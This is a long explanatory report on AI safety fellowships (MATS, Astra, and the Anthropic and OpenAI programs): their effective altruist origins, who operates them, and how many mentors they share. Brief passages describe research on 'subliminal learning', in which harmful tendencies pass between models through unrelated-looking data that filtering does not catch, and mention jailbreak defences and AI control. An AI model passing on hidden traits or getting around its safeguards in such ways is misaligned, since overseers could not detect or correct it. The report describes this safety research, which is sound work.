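# AI safety fellowships run by companies, governments and universities: are they separate from the effective altruist pipelines?

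## The fellowships and how to tell whether they share an origin

An AI safety fellowship is a paid, fixed-term program in which a newcomer does research under an experienced mentor, usually for two to six months. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because they pursue goals nobody intended. Few universities teach it as a separate subject, and employers in the field like to see some finished research before they hire, which makes it hard for newcomers to enter. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, calls mentored research programs the most common route into a research role for people from outside the field.

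Fellowships also steer what newcomers work on. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026) gathers the project lists of four programs and treats each project as a bet about where the next researchers should train.

The first large fellowships came out of the effective altruism movement. Anthropic and OpenAI have since started their own, and government institutes and university centers also take in newcomers. These programs may give applicants a wide choice, or they may share a small set of mentors and organizers who see the same applicants. The difference matters to an applicant whom one program has just turned down.

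Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good. It took shape around 2010 among philosophers in Oxford, including Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and many of its early followers gave money to global health charities. A growing part of the movement came to think that the largest risks to humanity's future were badly neglected, and ranked AI near the top of them. Student groups, reading courses, career advice and grants followed. Open Philanthropy, a major funder with roots in the movement, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. EA has no membership roll, and plenty of people take its money or attend its events without adopting the label, so it is much easier to find out who founded a program than what the people in it believe.

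### How MATS began

MATS, the largest of the fellowships, started in autumn 2021 as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a Stanford group concerned with threats to humanity's survival. It was first called SERI MATS, and MATS stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars. "Alignment" here means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. ozhang, evhub and Victor W (2021), writing under their forum usernames, announced the program in *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* when its trial run was nearly over.

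The trial was small. As SERI described it, the organizers asked the mentors of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course in Cambridge, to name promising participants. They interviewed those people and paid them to work ten hours a week for six weeks. Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, did all the mentoring. Each participant wrote a clearer, longer version of an earlier piece of alignment writing that Hubinger had chosen. He then judged the results and decided who went on to two months of original research.

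Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 in grants for that first round. The money went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that helped with the finances. The sum for the second round was about $1.0 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*.

MATS has different founders depending on which start is counted. ARM Fund's *Viktor Warlop, Oliver Zhang*, a grant page for the second round, credits Warlop and Zhang with running the first. MATS today names Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith as its co-founders. Kidd came to MATS through effective altruism, having organized a group at the University of Queensland from 2018 to 2021 before becoming co-executive director of MATS in 2022. In BlueDot Impact's podcast episode *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, Kidd says that discovering effective altruism during a physics doctorate prompted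 a change in career direction.

On this record, MATS is an EA-founded pipeline, meaning a training or fellowship program started by people or groups active in effective altruism, regardless of its current label. MATS has since become an independent charity, and its name now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security. The 2021 organizers wanted people who would reason about alignment from first principles rather than run experiments, but the current program has seven tracks, including hands-on experiments, policy, computer security and biosecurity.

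### What a cohort does, and how large MATS has grown

A MATS fellow works full time for 10 to 12 weeks, usually in Berkeley or London. Within a track, fellows join a stream, in which one or more mentors lead projects on a shared research agenda. In some streams the mentor assigns the project. In the largest, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*, Anthropic runs a session at the start where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows try some out for about a week and then state their preferences. From the second week, each project has a primary mentor, normally the person who pitched it.

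Fellows then meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between. A MATS research manager also checks in, helps with stalled projects and gives career advice. Fellows write a research plan partway through and present their results at a symposium at the end. For the cohort that begins in January 2027, MATS pays $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel, with a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month for technical projects.

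After the first 12 weeks, fellows can apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funding, which depends on their mentor's endorsement and a blind review of their work. According to MATS (2026), about three quarters continue, and the extension makes up roughly 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program. Most fellows are therefore in MATS for nine months or more, long enough for a mentor and a fellow to become regular collaborators.

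MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors in the first full-scale cohort. The winter 2023–24 cohort had 63 fellows. MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, and later that year it added an autumn cohort, bringing the total to three cohorts a year. It counted 631 alumni by the time it recruited for winter 2027.

### The other programs

Several smaller programs have similar origins. ERA began as the summer fellowship of the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative. Pivotal was formerly the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, which the EA Forum's *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)* lists as a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland. Arcadia Impact, the organization behind LASR Labs, used to be the London EA Hub. The link is looser for ARENA, an engineering bootcamp that McDougall founded and that prepares people for research fellowships, though Open Philanthropy has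 supported it too.

A lab-run fellowship is one where a company building frontier AI models funds the program and mentors the fellows. In the company and government rows below, the sponsor and operator are often different organizations.

| Program | Kind | Sponsor | Operator | First cohort | Length and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | EA-founded | Charitable grants | MATS Research; SERI at first | 2021 | 10–12 weeks, plus optional 6–12 months; 120 fellows planned for summer 2026 |
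| ERA | EA-founded | Charitable grants | ERA | By 2022 | 10 weeks; 24 places in 2022 |
| Pivotal | EA-founded | Charitable grants | Pivotal Research | 2021 | 9 weeks in 2024 |
| LASR Labs | EA-founded | Charitable grants | Arcadia Impact | By 2024; earlier as AI Safety Hub Labs | 13 weeks, in teams of 3–4 |
| ARENA | EA-founded | Charitable grants | ARENA | By 2023 | 4–5 weeks |
| Astra | Nonprofit | Constellation, a Berkeley research center | Constellation | Winter 2023–24 | 5 months |
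| Anthropic Fellows Program | Company | Anthropic | Anthropic, with Constellation | 2025 | 4–6 months |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Company | OpenAI | OpenAI, with Constellation | 2026 | About 5 months |
| UK AISI mentoring in MATS | Government | UK AI Security Institute supplies the mentors | MATS | By 2026 | As for MATS |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI internship | University | University of California, Berkeley | The center | Before 2020 | About 3–4 months |

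The government row is an odd entry in a list of alternatives because its fellows apply to MATS, though they work with researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The sponsor's name is not enough to decide whether to call it a government route or a MATS route.

### Five checks

A program's lineage is where its founders, operators, mentors and selection methods came from. Two programs can share a lineage and still decide everything independently now, and a program with no EA founder can later depend on the older pipelines for most of what it does. Five checks help distinguish these cases.

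The first thing to check is the operator, the organization that takes applications, runs interviews and hosts fellows. A fellowship is more likely to be independent if the sponsor's own staff read the applications and decide who gets in. If a nonprofit that grew out of the older pipelines makes the first cut, the fellowship probably depends on those pipelines, because the sponsor never sees the applicants the nonprofit rejects. A fellowship's name and legal form don't settle the question. ERA separated from its Cambridge parent but kept running the same fellowship. Its organizers said they changed the name because people confused five groups with nearly identical acronyms, and because they hoped to reach a somewhat different audience. A university's name doesn't establish independence either, since SERI and its Cambridge counterpart both began inside universities.

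Mentors matter because they often choose fellows as well as teach them. At MATS, mentors rank the applicants to their streams, and a matching process combines those rankings with the applicants' preferences. On this check, a company program looks independent if most of its mentors have never worked with an EA-founded program, and dependent if the same people pick fellows for both programs in the same year.

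A few shared names are weak evidence that two programs have a common origin. Kidd estimates that 2,000 to 4,000 people work in the field full-time. If all 631 MATS alumni still worked in it, they would make up between 16 and 32 percent. Some have left, so the real share is lower, but a company that chose its mentors from the field at random could still expect to include some former MATS fellows. An overlap also doesn't show which program borrowed from the other. Hubinger mentored the first MATS trial while at MIRI and later joined Anthropic. If Hubinger mentors in a company program, that program shares a person with MATS whether or not MATS had any role in it.

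A fellowship's dependence on the effective altruist pipeline shows in what the people it admits already knew or had done. The early MATS rounds are a clear case of dependence. The 2021 organizers found their candidates through the mentors of one reading course. In 2022 SERI described the ideal applicant as someone who understood the field as well as a person who had completed that course, which EA Cambridge ran. Admissions to a newer program suggest independence if good machine-learning researchers who have never read the course material get in about as often as those who have. A coding test doesn't help to tell dependent programs from independent ones, because almost any technical employer would set one. Nor does a stated welcome to people of all backgrounds, since MATS itself now tells applicants that they need no prior AI safety experience.

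Two programs can use different selection rules and still draw from the same people, so their applicant pools need a separate check. If the pools were separate, few people would appear on both lists of applicants, and most would have heard of the newer program through a channel such as a machine-learning conference or a civil service notice. If half of its applicants had also applied to MATS in the same season, or had come through an EA student group, the pools would not be separate in any useful sense. The total number of applicants isn't enough to tell these cases apart, because two thousand applicants might be newcomers to the field or the same people who applied to MATS a month earlier. Advertisements are also weak evidence. The listing *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* on effective altruism's own opportunities board shows where MATS looked for applicants, but not how many came from there.

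Later careers are the weakest of the five. It is some evidence of a separate route if fellows go on to employers that the EA-founded programs rarely supply, such as ministries, product teams or ordinary university departments. Moving from ARENA to a company fellowship and then to a job at a nonprofit that MATS alumni founded is evidence of a connected one. But the field has a limited number of employers, so fellows from two programs may both end up at Anthropic only because it hires a lot of people. Their jobs also don't show whether the fellowship made any difference to them. A near-miss comparison, between accepted applicants and those the program only just rejected, would help estimate that.

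The checks deliberately leave out funding because it works badly as a test of independence. A company pays for its own fellowship, so every lab-run fellowship would pass regardless of who chose the fellows. Operator and selection deserve the most weight because they determine who gets a place. Funding is still good evidence about a program's history. Open Philanthropy backed all five of the EA-founded programs in the table, including a grant of $286,500 to Pivotal's predecessor. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator AI Safety Technical Program 2025* records another of £817,200 to ARENA.

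A fellowship can pass some of these checks and fail others. Suppose an imaginary chipmaker, Corvane, opens a four-month safety fellowship for 20 people. It passes the operator check because its own recruiters read every application and the fellows work in its offices. It fails the mentor check because 8 of its 10 mentors also mentored at MATS that year. Of the 20 fellows, 13 had already been through MATS or ARENA, which suggests a problem with selection or with the applicant pool, but one cannot tell which without seeing who else applied. The MATS and ARENA alumni may have done better on the work test, or hardly anyone else may have heard of the program. Corvane runs its own fellowship but depends on the older pipelines for most of its mentors and fellows.

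### History, people and beliefs

Arguments about these programs tend to slide between claims that need quite different evidence.

Two programs share a history if they go back to the same founders, grants or methods. Old announcements and grant records can establish this, and later changes to a program don't alter it. MATS has EA history in this sense, and would still have it if none of its current staff had ties to the movement.

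Two programs share people today if the same individuals run, mentor or advise both. Kidd, for instance, advises Pivotal and co-founded the London Initiative for Safe AI with Smith. LASR Labs hosts its participants in the initiative's office, where ARENA and Pivotal also have people. These would count as current ties even if the four programs had unrelated origins. They can also end, as when an adviser steps down or a lease expires, without changing the programs' history.

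A fellowship's founding story and staff list cannot establish whether the people involved share effective altruist beliefs. According to the biographies that MATS publishes, some of its staff organized effective altruism groups in Boston, in San Diego or at Columbia University. Others came from Uber, Google, the US State Department and the data office of a baseball team, and their biographies do not mention the movement. The only way to know what any of them believe now is to ask, since a former student organizer may have dropped the ideas years ago and a former diplomat may hold them firmly. Joining a three-month research project does not commit a fellow to the staff's beliefs, and hiring that fellow later commits an employer even less.

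The inference also fails in the other direction. A committed effective altruist can enter the field through a company program that has had no dealings with any EA-founded program, and their participation doesn't make the company program less independent.

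## Who runs the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships

Anthropic and OpenAI fund their safety fellowships and supply the mentors. Constellation, the Berkeley nonprofit that runs the Astra Fellowship, does much of the other work. It has handled Anthropic's applications and interviews, it takes questions from OpenAI's applicants, and fellows from both programs can work in its building. It is less clear how much say Constellation has in choosing the fellows.

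### Telling a sponsor from an operator

When one organization sponsors a fellowship and another runs it, the announcement usually features the sponsor, and the operator's name appears in the last paragraphs of the job posting, on the page the "apply" button opens, or in the contact address.

Anthropic advertised its AI Safety Fellow role on its own job board, so readers could easily miss that Constellation handled the applications. The page had boxes for a phone number and a CV, but beneath them Anthropic told applicants that they did not need to submit that form and should complete another one, from "our official hiring partner, Constellation."

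When a sponsor names a recruiting partner, it is good evidence of who handles the applications. An email address or a shared office is weaker evidence, because it shows only who answers questions or where people work.

It is harder to work out who employs the fellows and who sets the direction in the safety fellowships than in some other sponsored programs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Corps* (2026), for example, states both for a program unrelated to safety research, which pays 1,000 people early in their careers to spend a year at American nonprofits. Anthropic provides an initial $150 million and leads the overall strategy. CodePath, a nonprofit that teaches computer science to college students, legally employs the fellows and leads the program's activities during the year.

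### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic announced its fellowship in December 2024 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. Its researchers had finished about a dozen projects with outside collaborators over the previous year, and the company wanted to open that kind of work to more people. Applications were due by January 20, 2025, and Anthropic planned to match fellows with mentors in March. The fellows would then work full time for six months.

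The pilot was mainly for mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into AI safety, though Anthropic invited people at any stage to apply. Fellows would work with Anthropic's researchers for 40 hours a week but would not be Anthropic employees. The company hoped each fellow would produce a research paper as first or joint first author.

Later cohorts were shorter and more frequent. By early 2026 the program lasted four months, and one application round covered cohorts starting in May and July. Fellows in the United States received $3,850 a week, or about $200,000 a year, and each project had around $15,000 a month for computing. Fellows could work from Berkeley, London or home, but Anthropic did not sponsor visas, so they already needed the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada.

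The fellows also worked mostly outside Anthropic's systems. A typical project used models that anyone can download, or the paid interfaces that AI companies offer to outside developers. Few fellows need Anthropic's internal tools, so it is practical for another organization to host them.

Anthropic's mentors propose project ideas, and fellows choose among them and shape the project with the mentor, much as they do in the large MATS stream that Anthropic leads. One group of fellows studied what they called subliminal learning. They had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student acquired the preference, although the numbers had no visible connection with owls. Harmful tendencies could pass between models in the same way, and filtering the data did not prevent it. The effect appeared only when teacher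 and student shared the same base model.

Some of the fellows' work has gone directly into Anthropic's products. One fellow developed a way to respond to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The method uses a handful of successful attacks to block the whole class they belong to. Anthropic says the work became a key part of the safeguards it required for releasing a more dangerous class of models. The company therefore gets useful research as well as a chance to assess possible recruits.

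More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. That is about a third of the number of MATS alumni, in less than half the time. Anthropic does not break the total down by subject, which matters because the program has spread well beyond safety. By July 2026 it had five workstreams:

- AI safety
- AI security
- machine-learning systems and performance
- reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding good results
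- economics and societal impacts

Anthropic now separates safety and security projects from "capabilities-focused" ones, which aim to make models more powerful or efficient, so a fellow may never work on safety.

### Who handles Anthropic's applications

According to the early 2026 posting, Constellation managed applications and interviews as Anthropic's "official recruiting partner" and ran the Berkeley workspace. Applicants who clicked through from Anthropic's site reached Constellation's application portal, and Constellation emailed them updates. Anthropic used the same wording in its posting for security fellows.

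The selection process began with an application and a reference check, followed by technical tests and interviews, and then a research discussion. Constellation managed the interviews, which is a larger role than collecting CVs, though "managing" could mean anything from booking the calls to asking the questions.

In a July 7 posting for a cohort starting in late September, Anthropic (2026) again told applicants that Constellation managed applications and interviews. According to the posting, Constellation supported current fellows working on safety and security, while Anthropic directly supported those on capabilities projects. Everyone still applied through one portal, but Anthropic was working to separate safety and security applications from capabilities applications in future rounds.

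The change applied to at least one workstream by the next round. For the cohort starting in January 2027, Anthropic asked economics and policy applicants to apply on the job page itself and offered them workspace in San Francisco. The posting doesn't mention Constellation. Pay had risen to $4,615 a week, or about $240,000 a year. A September notice from the University of Southern California's engineering school (USC Viterbi, 2026) lists this track as the Anthropic Institute Fellows, alongside the safety, security and two machine-learning tracks.

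The July posting is the latest confirmation of Constellation's role in the safety workstream. Anthropic may have kept Constellation for the January cohort, since the separation it described was meant to pull capabilities applicants out of the shared system. The economics posting does not prove that Constellation had left the program, but the early 2026 wording may not still apply to everyone.

The split makes Anthropic's program hard to classify as a whole. An economist seeking a January 2027 place applied directly to the company, a route with no visible connection to Constellation, while a safety researcher who joined in 2026 applied through Constellation's portal and received its support. The fellows whose work is most like a MATS fellow's have the closest tie to an outside operator.

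### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI announced its own pilot program on April 6, 2026. It invited outside researchers, engineers and practitioners to work with OpenAI mentors from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). Each fellow was to produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems).

OpenAI's priority areas included safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, privacy-preserving safety methods and misuse that could cause severe harm. It also asked for work on "agentic oversight," the supervision of AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and on safeguards that continue to work as systems grow. It welcomed computer scientists, social scientists and specialists in privacy or human-computer interaction.

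Fellows get a monthly stipend, computing support and credits for OpenAI's API, but no access to its internal systems. They can work remotely or alongside other fellows at Constellation in Berkeley. Questions about applying went to an email address for OpenAI fellows at Constellation's domain.

The dates of both programs are further evidence of a link. According to a Constellation notice reproduced by Granted AI, a database of funding opportunities, Astra's autumn 2026 cohort also runs from September 14 to February 5, and its applications also closed on May 3. Astra's previous cohort was different, starting in January with a three-month program and an optional extension. The matching deadline alone might be a coincidence, but matching start and end dates as well make a shared schedule much more likely.

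It is less clear which organization set that schedule. OpenAI published its dates first, and a week later *Astra Fellowship* (bruce, 2026) reported on the EA Forum that Constellation had just opened Astra's applications. Constellation may have offered OpenAI a place in a cohort it had already planned, or the two may have agreed on dates together. Matching dates also have an ordinary practical benefit, because fellows who start together can share introductory sessions and an office.

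| | Anthropic safety fellows | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2026 dates | Late September, for 4 months | September 14 to February 5 | September 14 to February 5 |
| Deadline | Rolling | May 3 | May 3 |
| Applicants' contact | Constellation | Constellation | Constellation |
| Berkeley workspace | Constellation | Constellation | Constellation |
| Other locations | London or remote | Remote | London hub; remote in rare cases |
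| Pay | $3,850 a week | Monthly stipend | $8,400 a month |

Anthropic's pay works out at about twice Astra's, so the programs are not interchangeable for someone with offers from both.

OpenAI planned to notify successful applicants by July 25. On the announced schedule, the first cohort is a little past halfway in early December 2026, and its research is due by February. OpenAI did not give the number of places in its announcement. Constellation's website lists two OpenAI researchers, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, as mentors taking part through their company's fellowship. It is too early to judge the program by its fellows' research or later jobs.

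### Where Constellation came from

Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that does technical work on AI safety, originally set up Constellation as an office and ran it. In an early hiring notice on the EA Forum, Redwood described it as a shared space for "longtermist organizations." Longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is one of the most important things people can do now, has many supporters in effective altruism. Staff from Open Philanthropy, MIRI and the Alignment Research Center, another safety nonprofit, often worked there.

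Open Philanthropy supported the office with $3 million while it was still a Redwood project. By then, according to Open Philanthropy, people from roughly 20 organizations used the space. Two later grants, totaling $16.75 million, went toward research, workshops, residencies and fellowships, under an Open Philanthropy program for building the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. The three grants total $19.75 million, about a hundred times what Open Philanthropy recommended for the first round of MATS.

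Constellation, a research center, has since separated from Redwood and is now a project of the Constellation Institute, which it describes as an independent nonprofit. Besides Astra, Constellation runs a fellowship for established safety researchers, a three-month residency for generalists and an incubator for new organizations. The center receives more than 300 visitors a week.

Constellation's history ties it to the same movement as the EA-founded pipelines. Its founders built it for longtermist groups, advertised on the movement's forum and received large grants from the movement's best-known funder in this area. That history doesn't show what the people who now read applications believe.

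Astra is the clearest example of how Constellation runs a fellowship without a company sponsor. Constellation advertised the first cohort on the EA Forum, offering flexible dates and paid housing and travel. During that cohort, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean began working with Daniel Kokotajlo on a scenario about the near future of AI, which became *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project grew out of their collaboration.

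Constellation's Astra Fellowship now has an empirical stream, for experiments on AI models, and a strategy and governance stream. Fellows meet a mentor every week and a research manager separately, as they do at MATS. *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* describes a selection process that starts with a screening, followed by a coding test and reference check, then work tests and an interview. Empirical fellows get up to $15,000 a month for computing, about the same as Anthropic's fellows get. UK-based fellows can use the London Initiative for Safe AI's office, which also houses LASR Labs.

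Company researchers mentored in Astra before OpenAI had its own safety fellowship. Opportunities for Youth (2025), a website that reposts calls for applicants, listed mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for the January 2026 cohort. Constellation's later mentor page, *Astra Fellowship*, lists one Anthropic mentor and two OpenAI mentors. According to a note on the page, all three take part through their own organizations' safety fellowships, which those organizations run "in collaboration with Constellation."

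Astra and the company programs are separate fellowships, with different sponsors and, at least in Anthropic's case, very different pay. But the note shows that Constellation presents them to applicants as parts of a connected system. OpenAI's program seems to have taken over a role that OpenAI researchers had already played within Astra. Anthropic's history is different, because its program began in 2025, before the January 2026 Astra cohort.

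Constellation's own page is also better evidence of a working relationship than the shared building, since a landlord could rent desks to two companies without being involved in their fellowships. The phrase "in collaboration" describes joint work but is too vague to show how the partners divide it.

### Fellowships at other companies

It is unclear whether Google DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft runs a comparable safety fellowship. But Google DeepMind's researchers have trained newcomers through other organizations' programs. Scott Emmons, for example, was a mentor for Astra's January 2026 cohort. Larkin also lists Google DeepMind as a source of advisers for the MATS Residency, a salaried program in which researchers spend 6 to 24 months on their own safety agendas.

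A company's logo is a poor guide to who runs a fellowship, because a researcher at Google DeepMind can mentor a newcomer whom an outside nonprofit selects, pays and houses. Research internships at large technology companies are another way to do safety work, but interns usually join an internal team and may not work on safety at all. Neither arrangement is equivalent to Anthropic's or OpenAI's program, though one of the three companies could still have a small or recent fellowship.

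Anthropic has also added programs more closely tied to its own staff. The Anthropic Residency lasts six weeks to six months and is for professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI research. Anthropic prefers residents to work in its San Francisco offices, and they earn the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Anthropic says the residency builds on the Fellows Program. Applications for the current round closed on November 22.

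Its application links lead to Anthropic's job board, so the company may well recruit residents directly. The links don't prove this, because the same board once carried the fellows' posting, which sent applicants on to Constellation. A preference for Anthropic's own offices is stronger evidence that the company hosts residents itself.

Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* describes another program, which brings philosophers, lawyers, economists and others into the company for four months and pays them $100,000 to $167,000 for that time. Fellows test and improve how Anthropic's Claude models reason about hard questions in their fields. They also get access to internal evaluation tools, which would be harder to provide if an outside organization ran the program. The program is partly a way to improve the product, since fellows build training tasks for Claude, but it also gives people with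 weak programming skills a way into an AI company.

### How much a contractor decides

Constellation's involvement may matter less than it first appears to, since companies often hire recruiting firms without giving them control of the company. On this view, Anthropic and OpenAI decide what they want in a fellow, and Constellation finds people who fit.

Good evidence supports this reply. Anthropic's own researchers propose the projects and help match fellows with mentors. The company also has a strong reason to care who gets in, because it offered full-time jobs to between a quarter and a half of the fellows in earlier cohorts. It can also change the arrangement, as it did by supporting capabilities fellows itself. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that "we will review all submissions," which suggests that its staff help select fellows, although "we" could include a partner working on OpenAI's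 behalf.

Constellation differs from an ordinary recruiter in two ways. It runs its own fellowship in the same field, which recruiting firms seldom do, and has its own idea of a promising safety researcher. It also has connections that an outside firm would lack. Its *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* encourages applicants to include a referee from Constellation's network when they can, though that doesn't show that Constellation favors such people when it screens for Anthropic or OpenAI.

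The other weakness is that operators usually have to use judgment in applying the criteria. A pass mark on a coding test leaves little room for it, so two operators would let nearly the same people through. A reference check or an interview leaves more room. Even with the same written instructions, one reader may see a physicist with no safety background as a strong candidate from a new field, while another doubts that the applicant will stay in AI safety.

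An operator that screens applications first can decide most of them, even if the company makes the final selection. Suppose a fellowship receives 2,000 applications, the operator passes 200 to the company, and the company accepts 40. The operator has made 1,800 of the 1,960 rejections, or more than nine in ten.

Using one operator for several programs could also lead to the same selection mistakes in each. An applicant whom Constellation's reviewers underrate for Astra might also do badly with Anthropic and OpenAI for the same reason. This would be less of a problem if each company had its own reviewers and scoring guide, or if its staff reread a sample of rejected applications.

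The postings do not show which of these descriptions is right. Constellation managed interviews for Anthropic, but the public descriptions leave out who conducted each one, who wrote the scoring guide and who could overrule a rejection. For OpenAI, it is unclear even who did which part of the first screening. The companies also do not explain whether Constellation's reviewers can see how an applicant did in an earlier application to another program. Publishing the number of applicants each organization rejected at each stage would answer much of this without identifying anyone.

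## Whether the same people mentor in both

The companies supply their own mentors, many of whom also take fellows at MATS. Anthropic named 15 potential mentors for its safety fellows in early 2026, and nine of them are also in the Anthropic stream at MATS. The overlap is smaller in Anthropic's security workstream, and none of the mentors it names for reinforcement learning, machine-learning systems or economics are in the MATS stream. OpenAI's fellowship has too few publicly named mentors for a useful comparison.

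### Comparing two mentor lists

A fair comparison needs mentor lists from about the same time, because mentors join and leave between cohorts. The number of names on both lists, divided by the length of the company's list, is the share of the company's mentors who also work with the older program. Dividing the same number by the length of the older program's list gives the share of that program's mentors whom a fellow could also meet through the company.

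Matching mentors by name is safer than matching them by employer, because mentors change jobs. In May 2026, MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* (the page for its largest stream) listed the security researcher Milad Nasr under OpenAI. A later copy of the page lists Nasr under Anthropic. A few such moves would change the figures below, so it is safer to recount the names before reusing the figures.

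Anthropic calls the people on its list "potential" mentors and adds "amongst others," so some of them may never take a fellow, and some people who do may be missing. It also doesn't give the number of fellows each mentor supervises, so the share of fellows supervised by mentors who also work with MATS could be very different from those mentors' share of the list. If the nine shared mentors took one fellow each and the other six took four each, 60% of the mentors would also work with MATS, but they would supervise only 9 of the 33 fellows, or 27%.

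MATS's stream pages also have gaps. MATS gives "Ethan, Buck S, Evan" as examples of people who pitch projects and become primary mentors, but only Ethan Perez is on the stream's list. Some company staff run separate streams. MATS's *Keri Warr* describes one led by the technical lead of Anthropic's infrastructure security team. A count of mentors in the Anthropic stream would miss this person.

### Anthropic's list and the MATS stream

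Nine people are on both mentor lists: Ethan Perez, Sam Bowman, Samuel Marks, Joe Benton, Nicholas Carlini, Trenton Bricken, Sara Price, Fabien Roger and Kyle Fish. They make up 60% of the 15 mentors Anthropic named in its posting for cohorts starting in May and July 2026, and 82% of the 11 mentors in the MATS stream, as listed on MATS's page *Anthropic* on November 22. Anthropic repeated the same 15 names in March.

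Those two lists are several months apart, so lists closer in date would make a better comparison. The later copy of MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* seems to belong to the summer 2026 cohort, which ran from June through August. It has the same 11 mentors plus Nasr and Scott Emmons. By July, Anthropic had cut its safety list to 13 names, which no longer included Jan Leike and Carlini. That list was for a cohort starting in late September, about when MATS began its autumn cohort.

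| Anthropic's safety list | MATS stream | Names on both | Share of Anthropic's list | Share of MATS stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026, 15 names | November 2026, 11 names | 9 | 60% | 82% |
| January 2026, 15 names | Summer 2026, 13 names | 9 | 60% | 69% |
| July 2026, 13 names | November 2026, 11 names | 8 | 62% | 73% |

The choice of dates hardly affects Anthropic's side of the comparison. It matters more for the MATS stream, but most of the stream's mentors are on Anthropic's list in every version.

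Two people outside the count have ties to both programs. Jack Lindsey mentors in the MATS stream and isn't among Anthropic's 15, but the same posting credits Lindsey with mentoring a past fellows' project on tracing a model's internal steps. Stephen McAleer is therefore the only one of the 11 with no sign of a role in Anthropic's own program. Nina Panickssery is on Anthropic's list but not in the MATS stream. According to MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, Panickssery was a MATS fellow in 2023 and has mentored there.

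The overlap looks much smaller as a share of MATS, where the nine made up only about 9% of the mentors planned for summer 2026. Many of the mentors listed for Anthropic's safety fellowship also mentor at MATS, but a MATS applicant interested in policy or pure mathematics might never meet one of the nine.

### How much overlap chance would produce

Two lists from the same company will share some names by chance. If both were random draws from a pool of N people, each of the 11 MATS mentors would have a 15-in-N chance of being on Anthropic's list, so we would expect 15 × 11 / N shared names. The lists share nine, which would imply a pool of about 18 people. The other two pairings in the table give pools of about 22 and 18.

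Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They tag one catch, release it and count how many tagged fish turn up in the next. Here the estimate is 18 people, only one more than the 17 already on the two lists. If that is right, almost everyone at Anthropic who could mentor an outsider was on at least one list.

The real pool is larger, with at least 35 people who mentor outsiders or have offered to, counting all five of Anthropic's workstreams and the MATS stream. Lists of 15 and 11 names drawn at random from a pool of 35 would share between four and five names on average, and nine or more only about once in 400 tries, so luck is a poor explanation for the overlap.

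But nobody drew these lists at random. Anthropic's safety fellows work on five main areas:

- scalable oversight, meaning the supervision of AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors
- robustness and AI control, which includes limiting the harm a model could do if it tried to get around its safeguards
- "model organisms," which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study how it happens
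- the internal workings of models
- AI welfare

The MATS stream covers all five research areas and adds security. The mentors on both lists therefore come mostly from the people at Anthropic who do that research, and an Anthropic economist was unlikely to be on either.

Working habits further increase the number of people who mentor in both. Mentors in the MATS stream share one application and one set of research tools, and they often supervise projects together. It is easier to start mentoring when a colleague already does it and has the code set up. Someone who has supervised a few outsiders also knows which projects fit into three or four months, which is useful in either program.

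The overlap is therefore good evidence that a small group of Anthropic staff mentor outsiders through two channels, but it is little evidence of whether the group came from effective altruism. Colleagues who enjoy supervising newcomers would produce the same nine names whether or not any of them had been involved in effective altruism. Carlini came to Anthropic from Google DeepMind. Bowman is on leave from a professorship at New York University and has studied neural language models since 2012. Roger has a closer tie to the older institutions, but only through a former job at Redwood Research, the nonprofit that set up Constellation.

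The overlap in mentors also does not show which program influenced the other. Researchers at Anthropic were already working with outsiders before the company launched its fellowship, which may have formalized that work.

### Anthropic mentors with no visible link to MATS

Anthropic's newer workstreams are the obvious place to look for mentors who have never had anything to do with the older programs.

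Anthropic lists seven mentors for reinforcement learning, two for machine-learning systems, and five for economics and policy (Anthropic, 2026), including Jack Clark and Peter McCrory. None of these 14 people is in the MATS stream. Anthropic named five security mentors in January and kept the same five in May. Two of them, Carlini and Warr, also mentor at MATS.

Anthropic has named 33 different mentors across all the workstreams, and 10 of them (30%) also mentor at MATS. That is half the share for safety alone.

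However, most of the separation is in work that a safety researcher might not want to do. Reinforcement learning fellows may build training tasks that make Claude better at something in their own field, although some projects concern safety. Systems fellows may write a simulator for the specialized chips that run AI models. Someone who wants to work inside an AI company has a route here with no visible tie to MATS, but it doesn't help a newcomer who wants to study deceptive models and whom MATS has just rejected.

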